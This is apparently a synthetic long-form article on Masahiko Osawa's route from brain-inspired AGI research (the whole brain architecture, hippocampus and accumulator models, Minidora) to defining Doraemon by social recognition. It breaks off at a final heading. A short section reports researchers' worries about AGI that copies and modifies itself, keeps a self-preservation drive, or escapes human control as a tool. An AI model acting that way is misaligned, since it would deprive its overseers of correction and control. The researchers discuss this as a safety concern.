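# Masahiko Osawa on brain-inspired routes to artificial general intelligence

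## The whole brain architecture approach and Osawa's part in it

Masahiko Osawa (大澤正彦) is an artificial intelligence researcher at Nihon University in Tokyo who wants to build a real Doraemon, the robot cat who lives with the schoolboy Nobita in a Japanese comic. Keio University's *Building a Truly Caring Doraemon Through Japan’s World-Leading HAI Technology*, an interview from the winter of 2026, gives 2044 as Osawa's target for finishing the project. As a student, Osawa joined researchers who hoped to achieve artificial general intelligence by learning from the design of the brain, and founded a large group of young people around that idea. Osawa's work later shifted its focus to human-agent interaction (HAI), the study and design of systems in which people and robots or software agents act together. Judging how far Osawa's route to Doraemon still depends on the brain also requires considering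 Osawa's views on deep learning and the language models that came out of it.

### General intelligence and deep learning

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can acquire many different skills, as people do, instead of being built for one task. Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise (2014) used the term in this sense in *汎用人工知能の研究動向* ("Research trends in AGI"). They wrote that AI research began with that aim but drifted towards single-purpose systems because nobody could see how to reach it. Hiroshi Yamakawa soon afterwards became head of the AI laboratory at the internet company Dwango. In his 2017 lecture slides, *全脳アーキテクチャ・アプローチ* ("The whole brain architecture approach"), he added that an AGI should solve problems its designers never foresaw. A program that only switches between many single-task systems falls short of this, because nothing it learns in one task helps it with the next.

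Deep learning is a way of training artificial neural networks that have many layers. These networks consist of simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, and a training program adjusts the strength of the connections until the network's output fits the examples. In a network that recognises faces, the first layers learn to respond to edges, later ones to small parts of a face, and the last ones to whole faces, without a programmer specifying these features.

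Yamakawa thought this supplied the half of intelligence that AI had lacked. In a 2017 interview, Future of Life Institute's *Full Transcript*, Yamakawa contrasted "adult" AI with "child" AI. Programmers could build adult abilities such as logic and calculation because people can explain how they do them. Nobody can explain how a small child learns to recognise or move an object, so child AI had to wait until machines could learn such skills from large amounts of data. Deep learning still needed plenty of data within one fixed task, though. The wider the range of situations a system has to handle, the less data it has for each. In the slides, Yamakawa identified the remaining problem as how to reuse knowledge from one domain in another where data are scarce. People do this all the time, so Yamakawa looked to the brain for hints.

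### From brain organs to software modules

The whole brain architecture approach is an engineering programme to build human-like AGI by combining machine-learning modules in an arrangement based on the whole brain. It starts by treating the brain as a set of parts with different functions. These include the neocortex, which is the thin folded sheet on the outside, and the basal ganglia, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum, which lie beneath or behind it.

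The next step is to find a learning method that does roughly what each part does. Yuuji Ichisugi, a researcher at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, listed such methods in the 2015 slides *全脳アーキテクチャと大脳皮質モデル BESOM の実用化研究の構想* (a plan for research on the approach and on a model of the neocortex). Ichisugi matched the basal ganglia and the amygdala with reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards. The slides matched the hippocampus with an auto-associative network, which can recall a whole pattern from a fragment, and the cerebellum with a perceptron, an early, simple neural network. Ichisugi named several candidates for the neocortex, including the Bayesian network, a network of variables linked by probabilities.

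Developers then connect the modules the way the brain's organs are connected, using the connectome, the map of the brain's connections, as a guide. The "central hypothesis" in Yamakawa's slides is that the brain works by combining learning machines, each with a well-defined function, in a certain way, and that engineers who imitate this combination can build a general machine with human ability or more.

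Yamakawa (2021), in *The whole brain architecture approach*, uses the basal ganglia as an example. One standard model of learning from reward has a component that estimates the value of each possible action and another that computes an error, roughly the difference between the earlier prediction of reward and the updated one. Yamakawa assigns the first component to a group of cells in the striatum and the second to a part of the substantia nigra, whose dopamine signal serves as the error. A programmer who knows little neuroscience can use a diagram of this kind as a specification for writing software.

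Yamakawa's position on how closely to follow the brain shifted. The advice in the 2017 slides was to start with the coarsest possible model and add detail only where necessary. By 2021 Yamakawa judged that a division into large organs was too coarse to recreate behaviour, while modelling the chemistry inside a neuron would take too much computation to be worthwhile. The smallest unit became a population of neurons of one type within one region. The anatomy of these populations is partly known, but their computations are known for only a few regions. For the rest, Yamakawa proposes a method for guessing functions that fit the anatomy, so the wiring in these designs has firmer support than the functions assigned to the parts.

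Arakawa and colleagues distinguished architectures that aim to reproduce what the brain computes from large-scale simulations that aim to reproduce biological findings, such as the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland. The whole brain architecture is of the first kind and does not attempt to copy a brain neuron by neuron. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that the brain serves only "as a coarse reference". In the 2021 paper, Yamakawa accepts that simulation could well produce human-like intelligence if science fully worked out the brain's physical processes. But nobody can yet observe the activity of a whole brain in enough detail, and even a complete recording would not settle which process does what.

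### Why Yamakawa and Ichisugi chose the brain

Yamakawa's main reason for keeping close to the brain's layout is that it cuts the number of designs worth trying. Engineers can combine learning modules in an enormous number of ways, most of which will not produce general intelligence, and the brain is the only working example. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Yamakawa added that, in practice, many laboratories can work on separate parts of a shared plan, and that the plan exists before the parts do, much as the first Benz motor car took over the frame of earlier three-wheeled vehicles. Some parts also seemed to exist already, since Yamakawa estimated that deep learning could partly explain about half the functions of the neocortex. In the shorter version of the interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yamakawa gave 2030 as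 the average estimate for human-level AGI among people involved in the effort.

Ichisugi (2014), in *全脳アーキテクチャの解明を足がかりとした汎用人工知能の実現可能性* (on the feasibility of AGI by way of the whole brain architecture), rejects the idea that the brain runs on some undiscovered principle, calling it a modern form of vitalism, the belief in a special life force. Ichisugi points out that the successful models in computational neuroscience all use ordinary information processing that a computer can reproduce. To explain why brains still outperform computers, Ichisugi starts from the "no free lunch" theorem in machine learning, which suggests that a learning method does well only if it has assumptions about its problems built in. Evolution has had a very long time to build assumptions about the real world into the brain. Some are general, such as that the world is organised in hierarchies, and others are specific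 to areas of the neocortex, such as those for vision or language. Neuroscience can help engineers identify these assumptions.

I find this the more interesting of the two arguments, because it says what exactly there is to copy.

 It loses force to the extent that a system can learn such assumptions from data.

The approach also lacked a precedent. Yamakawa's slides list cases in which engineers borrowed a single component from nature, such as the quiet train pantograph modelled on the owl. For whole systems borrowed from an organism, they contain only a question about whether any actual examples exist. The step from parts to whole has been slow since then. Ichisugi, Takahashi and colleagues described a brain-like AGI design in a later report, *強化学習で行動・推論・対話の制御プログラムを獲得する脳型AGIアーキテクチャの設計*. They had tested the individual components and expected that these could be combined.

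### Risk, and AI in harmony with people

Both researchers expected AGI to be dangerous as well as useful. Ichisugi thought an artificial brain would have roughly human powers of discovery and problem-solving, with speed and memory limited only by what its owner would pay for. Ichisugi saw the serious danger in its lack of a natural lifespan and its ability to easily copy and modify itself. Robots on the market, Ichisugi argued, should have no more strength, learning ability or reasoning ability than their work requires. Ichisugi also considered highly intelligent robots potential weapons and thought governments should regulate their development, manufacture and possession accordingly.

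Yamakawa worried that technology in general was making it easier for people to wipe each other out, and that AI was speeding this up. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that people with bamboo spears in a large field cannot wipe each other out, but people with bombs in a small room can. Human-level AGIs could also do AI research themselves, around the clock and in great numbers. Yamakawa thought it was not at all too early to work on safety.

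The stated vision of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, the non-profit that Yamakawa chairs, is a world in which AI exists in harmony with humanity. Yamakawa gave the Future of Life Institute two reasons why the brain-based approach should help. First, an AI built like a human brain would more easily come to share human values and would be easier to talk to, even if it became more intelligent than people. Second, an AGI that many people develop in the open, on a common plan, is hard for any one company to own. Yamakawa hoped it would become a public good, with the wealth it created shared among everyone.

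The first of these reasons is hard to reconcile with Ichisugi's paper. Ichisugi argues that human emotions and desires evolved to secure offspring, and that engineers have no need to copy them. In Ichisugi's view, engineers should design the machine's rewards so that it serves people, and keep any drive for self-preservation weak. If Ichisugi is right, a brain-like layout does not by itself give a machine human values, and the machine's safety depends on how well engineers choose its rewards. In *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity"), Yamakawa (2024) doubts that people can keep a superintelligence under control as a mere tool, and proposes a new role for brain-like AGI as a go-between that could build trust between humans and the superintelligence.

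### How Osawa came in

The movement began as a series of public meetings. Ichisugi, Yamakawa and Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, set up the Whole Brain Architecture study group in the autumn of 2013. According to Ichisugi's slides for the group's 37th meeting, *第37回 全脳アーキテクチャ勉強会*, about 100 people came to the first session that December and about 250 to the second, on the neocortex and deep learning. Later sessions covered the hippocampus, decision-making and emotion.

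Osawa, then an undergraduate at Keio University, attended these meetings and founded the Whole Brain Architecture Future Leaders (全脳アーキテクチャ若手の会) with other young participants. It was independent of the study group, and Osawa told Keio University that its members included AI researchers and specialists in neuroscience, psychology and design. Interviews differ on whether Osawa first heard Yamakawa speak at a campus symposium as an undergraduate or as a master's student. The founding date is more certain. Yamakawa's slides give August 2014, and Keio's profile gives the summer of Osawa's fourth undergraduate year.

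The group grew to about 2,500 members according to *心を感じるロボットをみんなでつくる* ("Making robots with a heart, together"), a 2023 interview with Osawa in AD STUDIES, and to 2,600 according to tourism.jp's *We Ask AI Researcher Mr. Masahiko Osawa What Travel Will Look Like*. The latter calls it Japan's largest AI community. That is doubtful by membership alone, since the older study group's Facebook group already had more than 3,600 members in October 2016, although joining a Facebook group takes little commitment.

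Osawa also helped make the scientific case for the approach. In *Whole Brain Architecture Approach Is a Feasible Way*, Yamakawa, Osawa and Matsuo (2016) argue that deep learning had brought AI to the level of an infant, and that the main task left was general intelligence, which solves problems flexibly by combining reusable knowledge. They look to the connectome for a way to achieve it. The arguments about human-like values, public ownership and regulation do not appear in the paper's abstract and should be credited to Yamakawa and Ichisugi, not to Osawa.

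Osawa graduated from Keio in 2015 and completed a doctorate on an AGI theme there in March 2020. Osawa told AD STUDIES that no other researcher in Japan held a degree in that field. Nihon University appointed Osawa assistant professor in April 2020, director of its Research Institute for the Next-Generation Society that December, and associate professor in 2023. Osawa's brain-based technical proposals concern stages on the way to AGI, including a general intelligence at the level of a rat or mouse, and Minidora, a small character from the Doraemon comic that cannot speak natural language.

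## Osawa's proposals for reaching AGI by way of the brain

### The rodent stage

Researchers who plan to reach AGI by way of biology often start with a rat or a mouse rather than a human. A rat's brain is much smaller than a human's but has the same main parts, and neuroscientists can record from it and intervene in it in ways they rarely can with people. Rats also have a modest general intelligence. They can navigate, learn from rewards and cope with unfamiliar places without language.

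Osawa and Imai (2017), in *A Practical Application of Rodent-Level Cognitive Architecture to HAI*, treat rodent-level AGI as an important milestone in biologically inspired plans. Osawa was then a doctoral student in Michita Imai's laboratory at Keio. The two noticed that few people had proposed a real-world use for such a machine, which is a problem for a plan that may take decades. A rodent-level machine could not hold a conversation or follow written instructions, so there would be little reason to pay for it before the human-level version arrived.

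They proposed using it in human-agent interaction and offered practical case studies. The idea is plausible because people get on well with dogs and other animals that cannot talk, by guessing what the animal wants and adjusting to it. People could do the same with a robot that has a rodent's abilities.

In doctoral research, Osawa wanted to develop a cognitive architecture, an overall design for how the parts of a mind work together, for robots that interact with people. It would take rodents as its model and centre on the hippocampus. The project ran from April 2017 to March 2020, according to the record of Osawa's grant, *海馬に着目したRBMベース認知アーキテクチャの開発* (on a cognitive architecture focused on the hippocampus). The brain-inspired models that came out of this period draw mainly on the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the neocortex.

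### A memory model based on the hippocampus

In *Extended Models of Restricted Boltzmann Machine Focused on Structure of Hippocampus*, Osawa, Imai and Yamakawa (2016) asked what kinds of information processing arise from the unusual structure of the hippocampus. They picked out two features: new neurons appear in the dentate gyrus, and neurons in the CA3 area send signals back into CA3.

Osawa had already built versions of both into a memory model with Masafumi Hagiwara of Keio, described in *Proposal of a Memory Model using Deep Learning* (Osawa and Hagiwara, 2015). In the brain, new memories pass from a short-term store to the hippocampus, and from there slowly to the neocortex. The paper's starting point was that deep learning had a counterpart to the neocortex but none to the hippocampus, so data went straight into the long-term store.

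To fill the gap, Osawa and Hagiwara combined two kinds of neural network. A restricted Boltzmann machine has a visible layer, which holds the data, and a hidden layer, which learns a compressed description of them. It can also work in reverse, producing data from a description. An echo state network trains quickly because the connections within its middle layer are random and fixed, and only the connections to its output are trained. In the combined model, the Boltzmann machine compresses each frame of a video, and the echo state network predicts the next frame's description from the current one. The model can replay a whole sequence by feeding each prediction back in. Osawa and Hagiwara compare this loop to the one in CA3.

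The model represents new neurons as extra hidden units. When it receives unfamiliar data, it adds units and trains those, so that it does not overwrite what it learned earlier. It detects unfamiliar data by their energy, a quantity that training lowers for data the network has learned. Because its old memories are protected, the model can learn in large, fast steps. When no new data are coming in, it generates examples from memory and uses them to train an ordinary deep network that represents the neocortex. Osawa and Hagiwara also added a component, modelled on the amygdala, that adjusts the learning rate so that strongly emotional events leave a firmer memory.

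A separate perception module filters what reaches working memory. It compares the predicted description of each frame with the actual one, and lets the frame through with a probability that grows with the error. The content of working memory, M, then follows the rule

M(t+1) = J·x(t) + (1 − J)·M(t)

where x(t) is the current frame and J is 1 if the module lets it through and 0 if not. A predictable frame will usually leave working memory unchanged. Osawa and Hagiwara trained the network on a simple video of 16 frames and then played the video four times. The module let through 28 of the 64 frames. This is compression, but the network had already learned this exact video, and a perfect predictor would have let through nothing.

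In their other result, the hippocampus module learned 65 photographs of faces in 0.79 seconds, while a conventional deep-learning method took about 3,400 seconds, or nearly an hour. The advantage is smaller than these figures suggest, because the shorter time excludes the later training of the neocortex module. That training is as slow as before, and they argue only that the machine can do it while idle. The module also added one hidden unit for each photograph, and the comparison covers only running time, not how well either network would handle a new face. A more convincing advantage is that the machine can start learning before anyone has assembled a complete dataset, as an animal or a robot out in the world has to.

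### A robot that avoids unpleasant sounds

Osawa wrote in a 2018 report on the doctoral grant that techniques from the rodent-based architecture were being built into a telepresence robot, through which a person can see, hear and talk to people somewhere else. Osawa and Imai (2017) describe one version in *Learning of Unpleasant Stimuli and Expressing Avoiding Behavior of Semi-Autonomous Telepresence Robot*. The person talking to the robot holds it. It has a screen, a camera and a binaural microphone, which records sound separately for each ear so that the remote operator feels present in the room.

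The realism of binaural sound can also make it unpleasant. Osawa and Imai showed recordings of conversations to 11 people, who enjoyed the binaural sound more but also tended to find more things unpleasant. Over half disliked it when the speaker put a finger in the microphone, blew on it or shouted. Osawa and Imai therefore trained an echo state network to estimate how unpleasant a sound is. They used recordings of two people making the disliked sounds and, as an example of harmless sound, reading aloud from a story.

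An estimate of this kind jumps about from moment to moment, and a robot that reacted to every jump would twitch constantly. The part that decides when to react comes from research on the prefrontal cortex. Some neuroscientists think that certain cells there build up activity until it reaches a threshold, and that this helps to start a voluntary movement. The robot's version, which Osawa and Imai call an accumulator, uses the formula

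A(t) = r·A(t−1) + y(t)

where y(t) is the latest estimate of unpleasantness, A is the accumulated evidence and r is the share of the old evidence that carries over. Osawa and Imai set r to 0.3 and the threshold to 1.5. To take an invented example, a single estimate of 1.2 brings A to 1.2, and if the next estimate is zero, A falls to 0.36 and nothing happens. If the second estimate is also 1.2, A rises to 1.56 and the robot reacts. A then returns to zero, which prevents the robot from repeating the same reaction over and over.

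The robot reacts by turning its screen about 30 degrees to one side and making a beep that falls in pitch, which people in an earlier experiment had all interpreted as a sign of a negative state. At the same moment, it cuts the sound to the operator. This spares the operator the noise and lets the person holding the robot know that they have done something unpleasant.

Twelve people then operated the robot from another room while an experimenter made the three sounds. Each person tried a robot that reacted by itself, one that reacted when the operator told it to, and one that did not react. The two that reacted scored better than the third on enjoyment, willingness to use the robot again and the operator's impression of the speaker. The automatic robot reduced discomfort more than the manual one for two of the three sounds, although Osawa and Imai had expected it to do only about as well.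 Operators of the manual robot had to hear a sound before they could avoid it, while the automatic robot sometimes reacted so quickly that people did not notice the sound.

This is good evidence that automatic avoidance helps, at least with the three sounds the network had learned. It is weak evidence for borrowing from the brain, because none of the three robots reacted automatically without an accumulator. Ashihara, Osawa and colleagues (2017) come closer to testing the mechanism in *Proposal of Hierarchical Derepression Model using Prefrontal Accumulator Model*. Their accumulator combined the outputs of three image-recognition networks, which took turns adding evidence until one category crossed the threshold. On a standard set of small pictures, the networks were right 71 to 76 per cent of the time on their own and about 79 per cent with the accumulator. But an ordinary method of combining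 networks did just as well, at 78 to 79 per cent.

An accumulator may be more useful for controlling behaviour. Ashihara and colleagues point out that a deep-learning controller typically produces an action at every step, including many useless ones, while a robot with an accumulator can stay still until there is a reason to move. In a simulated penalty-kick task, they saw a robot with an accumulator learn to score faster than one with deep reinforcement learning alone, though they had not yet quantified the difference. *Hierarchical Multi Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Accumulator Based Arbitration Mode* (Takiguchi, Osawa and Imai, 2018) later extended the idea to several layers of learning modules, in which the more abstract aims of one layer help determine what the layer below does.

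### Minidora as a milestone

*Anthropomorphic Character as a Milestone of Artificial General Intelligence Research* (Osawa, Kawasaki and colleagues, 2017) proposed a human-like character with limited cognitive ability as an intermediate goal. A rat is a convenient target for neuroscientists, but it gives little guidance on how a robot should behave around people. Osawa and colleagues chose Minidora, a character that cannot speak natural language and needs help from people. They assume that it nevertheless shares our mental model, meaning that a person can make sense of Minidora by supposing that it sees the world much as they do.

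Osawa and colleagues see a machine's need for help as an advantage for both technical feasibility and social value. If a person can fill in what the machine lacks, engineers can build something useful before they have solved language or skilled handling of objects. As an example of the social value, Osawa later described to AD STUDIES a rubbish-bin robot by the researcher Michio Okada. It has no hands, so it fidgets beside a piece of rubbish until children come and put it in the bin.

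Suppose a small robot that doesn't use words has lost a ball under a sofa. It has to recognise the ball, work out that it cannot reach it, and find a person near enough to help. It then has to get the person's attention, perhaps with a beep, and look back and forth between the person and the ball. If the person picks up a cushion instead, the robot must recognise the mistake and try again. When the ball comes out, it must notice that it can stop asking.

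The person must recognize the beep as a request, guess that it is for the ball and not the sofa, know that the sofa can be moved, and be able and willing to move it. None of the robot's tasks requires it to speak in sentences, but several are hard, and they involve perception, planning and some grasp of what another person has understood. Osawa and colleagues therefore saw Minidora as a platform for research in pattern recognition as well as HAI. The grant record lists a related talk from the same year on how prediction relates to pauses when a robot that cannot speak words plays *shiritori*, a game in which each word must begin with the last sound of the one before.

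Reaching such a milestone may depend more on the helper than on the robot. A kind and imaginative person will find the ball for a robot that beeps at random, and children might well put rubbish in a bin that moves for no reason. Two laboratories could then report very different results with the same robot because one had volunteers who were more patient.

Osawa's later work contains something like a reply. Osawa told AD STUDIES that intelligence only exists together with an environment. A naked human in space or the deep sea cannot stay alive and so is no longer an intelligent system, although a program would be the same program there. On this view, researchers should study Nobita and Doraemon as a whole, and a test is not flawed because it measures the two together. In the final report on the grant, for the 2019 fiscal year, Osawa went further and defined AGI by whether the people who interact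 with a machine recognise it as AGI. Osawa concluded that mutual adaptation, in which the person and the machine each adjust to the other, is an especially important function for winning that recognition.

This is a reasonable view of what intelligence is, but an engineer still needs to know whether this year's robot is better than last year's. The telepresence experiment suggests a way to find out. The same 12 people tried all three robots, so the differences in their ratings reflect differences between the machines. A test of Minidora could compare it with a robot that makes the same gestures at random times. If people helped both robots equally, their help would be due to the people themselves rather than to the timing of Minidora's gestures.

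Generality is harder to test this way. A robot could get help with a hundred tasks by fidgeting the same way each time, without learning anything. To count as progress towards AGI, it would have to learn from the help, for example by asking for less over time or asking more precisely.

The doctoral project moved away from a single brain-like design. Osawa had planned one architecture well supported by neuroscience, but by 2018 was building three in parallel. One followed the whole brain of a rodent, one produced behaviour for robots such as the telepresence machine, and one estimated what another person was thinking. Osawa intended to merge them in the last year, but the final report instead presents the combination of neuroscience, engineering and cognitive science as a new research approach built around social recognition. The title of Osawa's doctoral thesis describes mutual adaptation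 between humans and agents as a step towards AGI and does not mention the brain. Osawa has continued to study mutual adaptation, and Osawa's fiscal 2024 research report to Nihon University describes combining models of other people's minds with large language models.

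## Doraemon and the idea that mind arises between people and machines

In the fourth year of university, Osawa belonged to a laboratory that worked intensively on deep learning, and looked down on people who studied human-agent interaction, thinking that they were playing with toy-like robots and that this had nothing to do with intelligence. Osawa told AD STUDIES that this view changed after a talk by Michita Imai on interaction and intelligence at a campus AI event. Osawa had taken intelligence to be something inside a computer or a robot, but began to suspect that interaction was its essence, and moved to Imai's laboratory in the second year of the master's course.

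When Osawa entered Keio from a technical high school, the other new students went to karaoke and got excited about songs that Osawa had never heard. Everyone loves Doraemon, and Osawa doubted that they would accept one made by someone whose values were so far from theirs. For about three years, Osawa avoided science and technology outside required classes, joined student clubs, volunteered with children and worked part-time in a department store. Osawa told tourism.jp that the original idea had been to beat everyone and build a Doraemon that would silence the people who had dismissed the dream. The later idea was to build it with other people, so that they would like it.

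### Why Osawa defines Doraemon by recognition

Osawa starts from the idea that intelligence depends on its environment. A Japanese person who goes abroad without knowing any English is a milder example than the naked human in space. People there would still see the visitor as an intelligent being, but the visitor would have trouble communicating. Osawa concludes that a system does not count as intelligence in an environment where it cannot function intelligently.

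The example doesn't quite support this. The traveller can still speak Japanese, and most people would say that the traveller still has the intelligence but can't use it. But a companion robot has to be useful to the people around it, so for Doraemon it may be enough that the environment determines how much an intelligence can do.

The Japanese word for mind, *kokoro*, also covers what English calls the heart. When Osawa asked a three-year-old girl where the mind is, she pointed to her chest. Adults usually choose the chest or the brain. Yet the body has no organ called the mind, and Osawa says nobody claims to have found a region for it in the brain either. People are sure they have minds but cannot prove it. Osawa therefore stopped aiming for a robot that has a mind and instead aimed for one that can connect with people, mind to mind.

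Engineers usually define success by listing the functions a system must have, which Osawa calls definition by functional requirements. Iida and Osawa (2025) formalise this in *社会的承認によって定義された心がある AI* ("AI with a mind defined by social recognition"). An artefact x is Y if it has every function in R, the set of functions someone has listed for the label Y. Nobody has found a set for the mind that most people would accept. People disagree even about small details of Doraemon. When Osawa asked on Twitter whether Doraemon's head should be hard or soft, 60 per cent said hard and 40 per cent soft. Following the majority would leave many people with a Doraemon unlike the one they imagined.

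Osawa instead proposes definition by social recognition, in which x is Y if every subject believes that x is Y. Friendship works this way, since few people check whether someone messages them weekly and helps in a crisis before calling them a friend. Iida and Osawa trace the term to Osawa's doctoral thesis and to the 2020 book *ドラえもんを本気でつくる* ("Building Doraemon for Real"). The National Diet Library's catalogue describes the book as an account of the future of people and robots by a researcher seriously working on Minidora.

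A real robot will still have either a hard head or a soft one, and social recognition does not resolve the disagreement in the poll. But the builders now only need people to accept the robot once they know it, rather than agree in advance on the head they want. Someone who had imagined a soft head might stop caring after a month with the robot.

Iida and Osawa admit that acceptance by everyone is unrealistic, and they suggest two ways to relax the rule. The first requires people to believe that x is Y only from some time after they start interacting with x. The second counts x as Y within a community if all its members believe it is. This second version is a large concession, since the same robot could be Doraemon in one nursery school and a toy in another.

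### What it takes to sense a mind

If recognition is the goal, Osawa needs an account of what people are doing when they recognise a mind. It comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three stances that people take when they predict or interpret behaviour. Osawa explains them with a smartphone:

- If you let go of the phone, you expect it to fall. This is the physical stance, which relies on the laws of nature.
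- If you swipe the screen, you expect the next page to appear. You aren't thinking about electrons in the touchscreen, because you have learned a rule about how the phone works. This is the design stance.
- If the phone rings and a friend says hello, you start talking. You ignore both the physics and the program, and interpret what you hear through what your friend means and wants. This is the intentional stance.

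Osawa equates sensing a mind in something with being able to predict and interpret it through the intentional stance. Iida and Osawa say only that the two seem to have something in common. The weaker claim is safer, because a chess player can ask what a chess program is trying to capture without believing it has a mind. In the smartphone example, too, the intentions belong to the friend on the other end, whereas Osawa wants people to take the intentional stance towards the machine itself.

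Osawa sees a practical benefit in this. People are often uneasy about a new AI technology but not about a new colleague, because they already have a rough idea of what people are like, which is enough to begin with. Similarly, grandparents who find a smartphone baffling may try it if a grandchild offers to practise with them. Osawa would like the technology itself to play the grandchild's part, so that it serves everyone and not only those who know a lot about it.

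### The three steps

The first step towards a robot with a mind is to build one in which people sense a mind, and to work out how they come to do so. Osawa's example is Okada's rubbish-bin robot, which cannot pick up litter itself. If it could, nobody would have to wonder what it wanted. A child who sees it fidget may suppose that it wants the litter and pick the litter up for it. By supposing this, the child supplies at least part of the robot's mind. A researcher would then try to model how the child got from seeing the movement to ascribing a wish.

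People can also lose the impression that a robot has a mind. In a research report for fiscal 2024, Osawa notes that a stopped robot may make a bad impression on people. Osawa and colleagues considered a design in which the agent's "soul" leaves the robot before the body stops.

In the second step, researchers program the process they found in people into the robot, so that the robot senses minds in people. Iida and Osawa call the result a model of others, which predicts and interprets another's mental states and behaviour. Osawa's laboratory was once organised along these lines, with one team making robots that seem to have minds and another writing programs to read people's minds. A third team helped to put the results into use.

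In the third step, the robot applies its model of others to its own behaviour and comes to recognise a mind in itself. Iida and Osawa argue that people already move between models of themselves and of others, guessing how others feel from how they would feel and copying what worked for someone else. People even do this with dogs and cats, whose brains differ considerably from ours, because the human mind is the only kind they can use as a guide. No programmer writes a component called "mind" at any stage. Osawa describes the scheme as provisional.

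### The problem of very simple machines

If a fidgeting bin is enough to make people sense a mind, recognition seems too easy to gain. For a 2026 doctoral thesis, *社会的受容性を志向するロブジェクト概念の提案とその教育分野への応用* (on turning everyday objects into robots), 本所然 built a lamp, a microphone and a mist-making device, and deliberately gave them only minimal autonomy and signs of purpose. That hardly gives a lamp a mind, but it may be good design. The thesis presents this approach as an alternative to robots modelled on people and animals, which can lead users to expect too much.

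Iida and Osawa write that if only humans are the judges, an AI that behaves as if it had a mind has one, however it works inside. To avoid this, they count the AI itself among the judges. It must then come to believe that it has a mind, and must reach that belief by a sound method. A bin that only fidgets fails because it has no model of anyone to apply to itself. A program that merely stores the sentence "I have a mind" presumably fails too.

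Requiring a "sound method" deals with the bin, but it sets a condition on how the machine works inside, and Osawa turned to social recognition to avoid having to list such conditions. The second step is also a problem because the robot learns to sense minds the way people do, and people sense one in a rubbish bin. A robot that copied them faithfully would make the same mistake, so its judgment about whether it has a mind would be weak evidence.

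The second step seems to me a more solid gain than the third, because researchers can check it by comparing the robot's predictions of what a person will do with what the person does. It is much less clear how anyone would check the third step.

Tadahiro Taniguchi, an AI researcher at Ritsumeikan University, holds a similar view of communication but expects more of the machine. In *大規模言語モデルが学ぶ「言語」を生む人間の意味生成の理解に向けて* (on how people create meaning), Taniguchi (2023) describes a mother who hears her baby cry and offers milk. The cry has no meaning until she interprets it. He also criticises AI researchers for treating intelligence as the ability to perform tasks.

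So far, the mother is doing much the same as the child beside Okada's bin, except that the baby really is hungry. Taniguchi thinks meaning ultimately depends on living things that have to survive in the world, and wants AI to become an autonomous participant that creates and interprets signs alongside people. Osawa's second step covers some of the interpreting, but none of the three steps gives the robot needs of its own.

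### A first test

Iida and Osawa also asked whether the later steps might make people more likely to recognise a mind. They supposed that people sense a mind more readily when an AI seems to be thinking the same way they are. To test this, they wrote short exchanges in which a person announces a plan and an AI advises against it. In one, the person plans to have a beer, either out of habit (the design stance) or because they want one and bought some yesterday (the intentional stance). The AI objects, either because there is a health check tomorrow (the design stance) or because it wants the person to stay healthy and they have been drinking too much lately (the intentional stance).

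Thirteen people aged 21 to 24 read 12 exchanges and rated the AI from 1 (a mere machine without a mind) to 7 (close to a human with a mind). In all three situations, they gave higher ratings when the AI spoke of wishes and beliefs. Whether the person had spoken in the same way made no clear difference, and in one situation a match lowered the rating. The results did not support the hypothesis.

Because few people took part and the text they read was invented, this is not strong evidence against the hypothesis either. The replies about wishes and beliefs were also longer, and one participant found their logic mechanical. Iida and Osawa suggest using video or real robots, and perhaps a longer period of interaction. They also suspect that the question was too vague, which they say could be a serious problem for any development based on social recognition. People who agree that a robot has a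 "mind" may mean different things by the word.

### What Osawa plans to finish by 2044

Osawa drew up the 30-year Doraemon plan in 2014 and divided it into quarters. By 2023 the first quarter was over, and Osawa had a definition of Doraemon and a prototype robot. By the halfway point in 2029, Osawa aims to have results from a "Community AI" project and better conditions for concentrating on Doraemon. Osawa's laboratory has also announced work with industry, including artience's *joint research on the concept of a future spent with AI agents*.

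In 塾's *日本が世界に誇る「HAI」のテクノロジーで人に寄り添う「ドラえもんを本気でつくる」* (2026), the Japanese original of the Keio interview, Osawa says that the 2044 "completion" date is for *kanryō* (the end of the project), not *kansei* (a perfected Doraemon). *Kansei* would imply a Doraemon that everyone in the world accepts, while Osawa believes that each person has their own. Osawa promises to work as hard as possible towards a perfected Doraemon and hopes that the experts and members of the public who take part will find happiness in the process.

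The strict form of Osawa's definition requires everyone to accept the robot as Doraemon, so the 2044 deadline is not a prediction that a robot will meet that definition. Osawa could end the project on time with a robot that only some people call Doraemon, and the interview gives no level of acceptance that would count as success.

### Whether this conflicts with the brain-based route

Yamakawa's approach locates intelligence in a mechanism and Osawa's later approach locates it in a relation, so they have different criteria for success. A machine that had every module of the whole brain architecture and solved problems its designers never foresaw would meet Yamakawa's description of AGI. It would not be Doraemon, however, if people found it cold and wanted nothing to do with it. A robot with no brain-like parts could be Doraemon if everyone, including the robot, accepted it.

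There is less conflict over how to build Doraemon. People would probably soon stop accepting a companion that forgot every conversation, and Osawa told Keio University that the work still includes research on the hippocampus. The second step also depends on knowing how people recognise minds, which cognitive science and neuroscience study. But a model of what a person infers from a fidgeting bin need not follow the wiring of the brain, so the brain becomes one source of ideas among several and no longer has to provide the overall plan.

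The hypothesis that Iida and Osawa tested could have linked the two routes more closely. If people recognised minds more readily in machines that thought like humans, engineers would have a reason to imitate human thinking even when another design worked as well. The hypothesis still lacks evidence, and it would support imitating human thought processes more directly than imitating the brain's anatomy.

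Doraemon also may not have to be an AGI, since the definition doesn't require many skills. A small group of children might accept a robot that, like Minidora, could do only a few things and needed their help.

I doubt that this would last or spread to everyone. In the comic, Nobita brings Doraemon one problem after another, so people who knew the story would expect the robot to handle problems its builders had not planned for. Many would stop believing in it when it failed. A robot would probably need something close to general intelligence to remain recognized as Doraemon over years and among strangers.

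## What Osawa says about deep learning and language models

A robot that can handle whatever Nobita asks became easier to imagine in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a deep-learning system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. Osawa started with a robot that could not speak in sentences and now uses LLMs in research. Osawa has explained this change only briefly, mostly in one interview, so the dates and exact wording matter.

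### From wordless robots to ChatGPT

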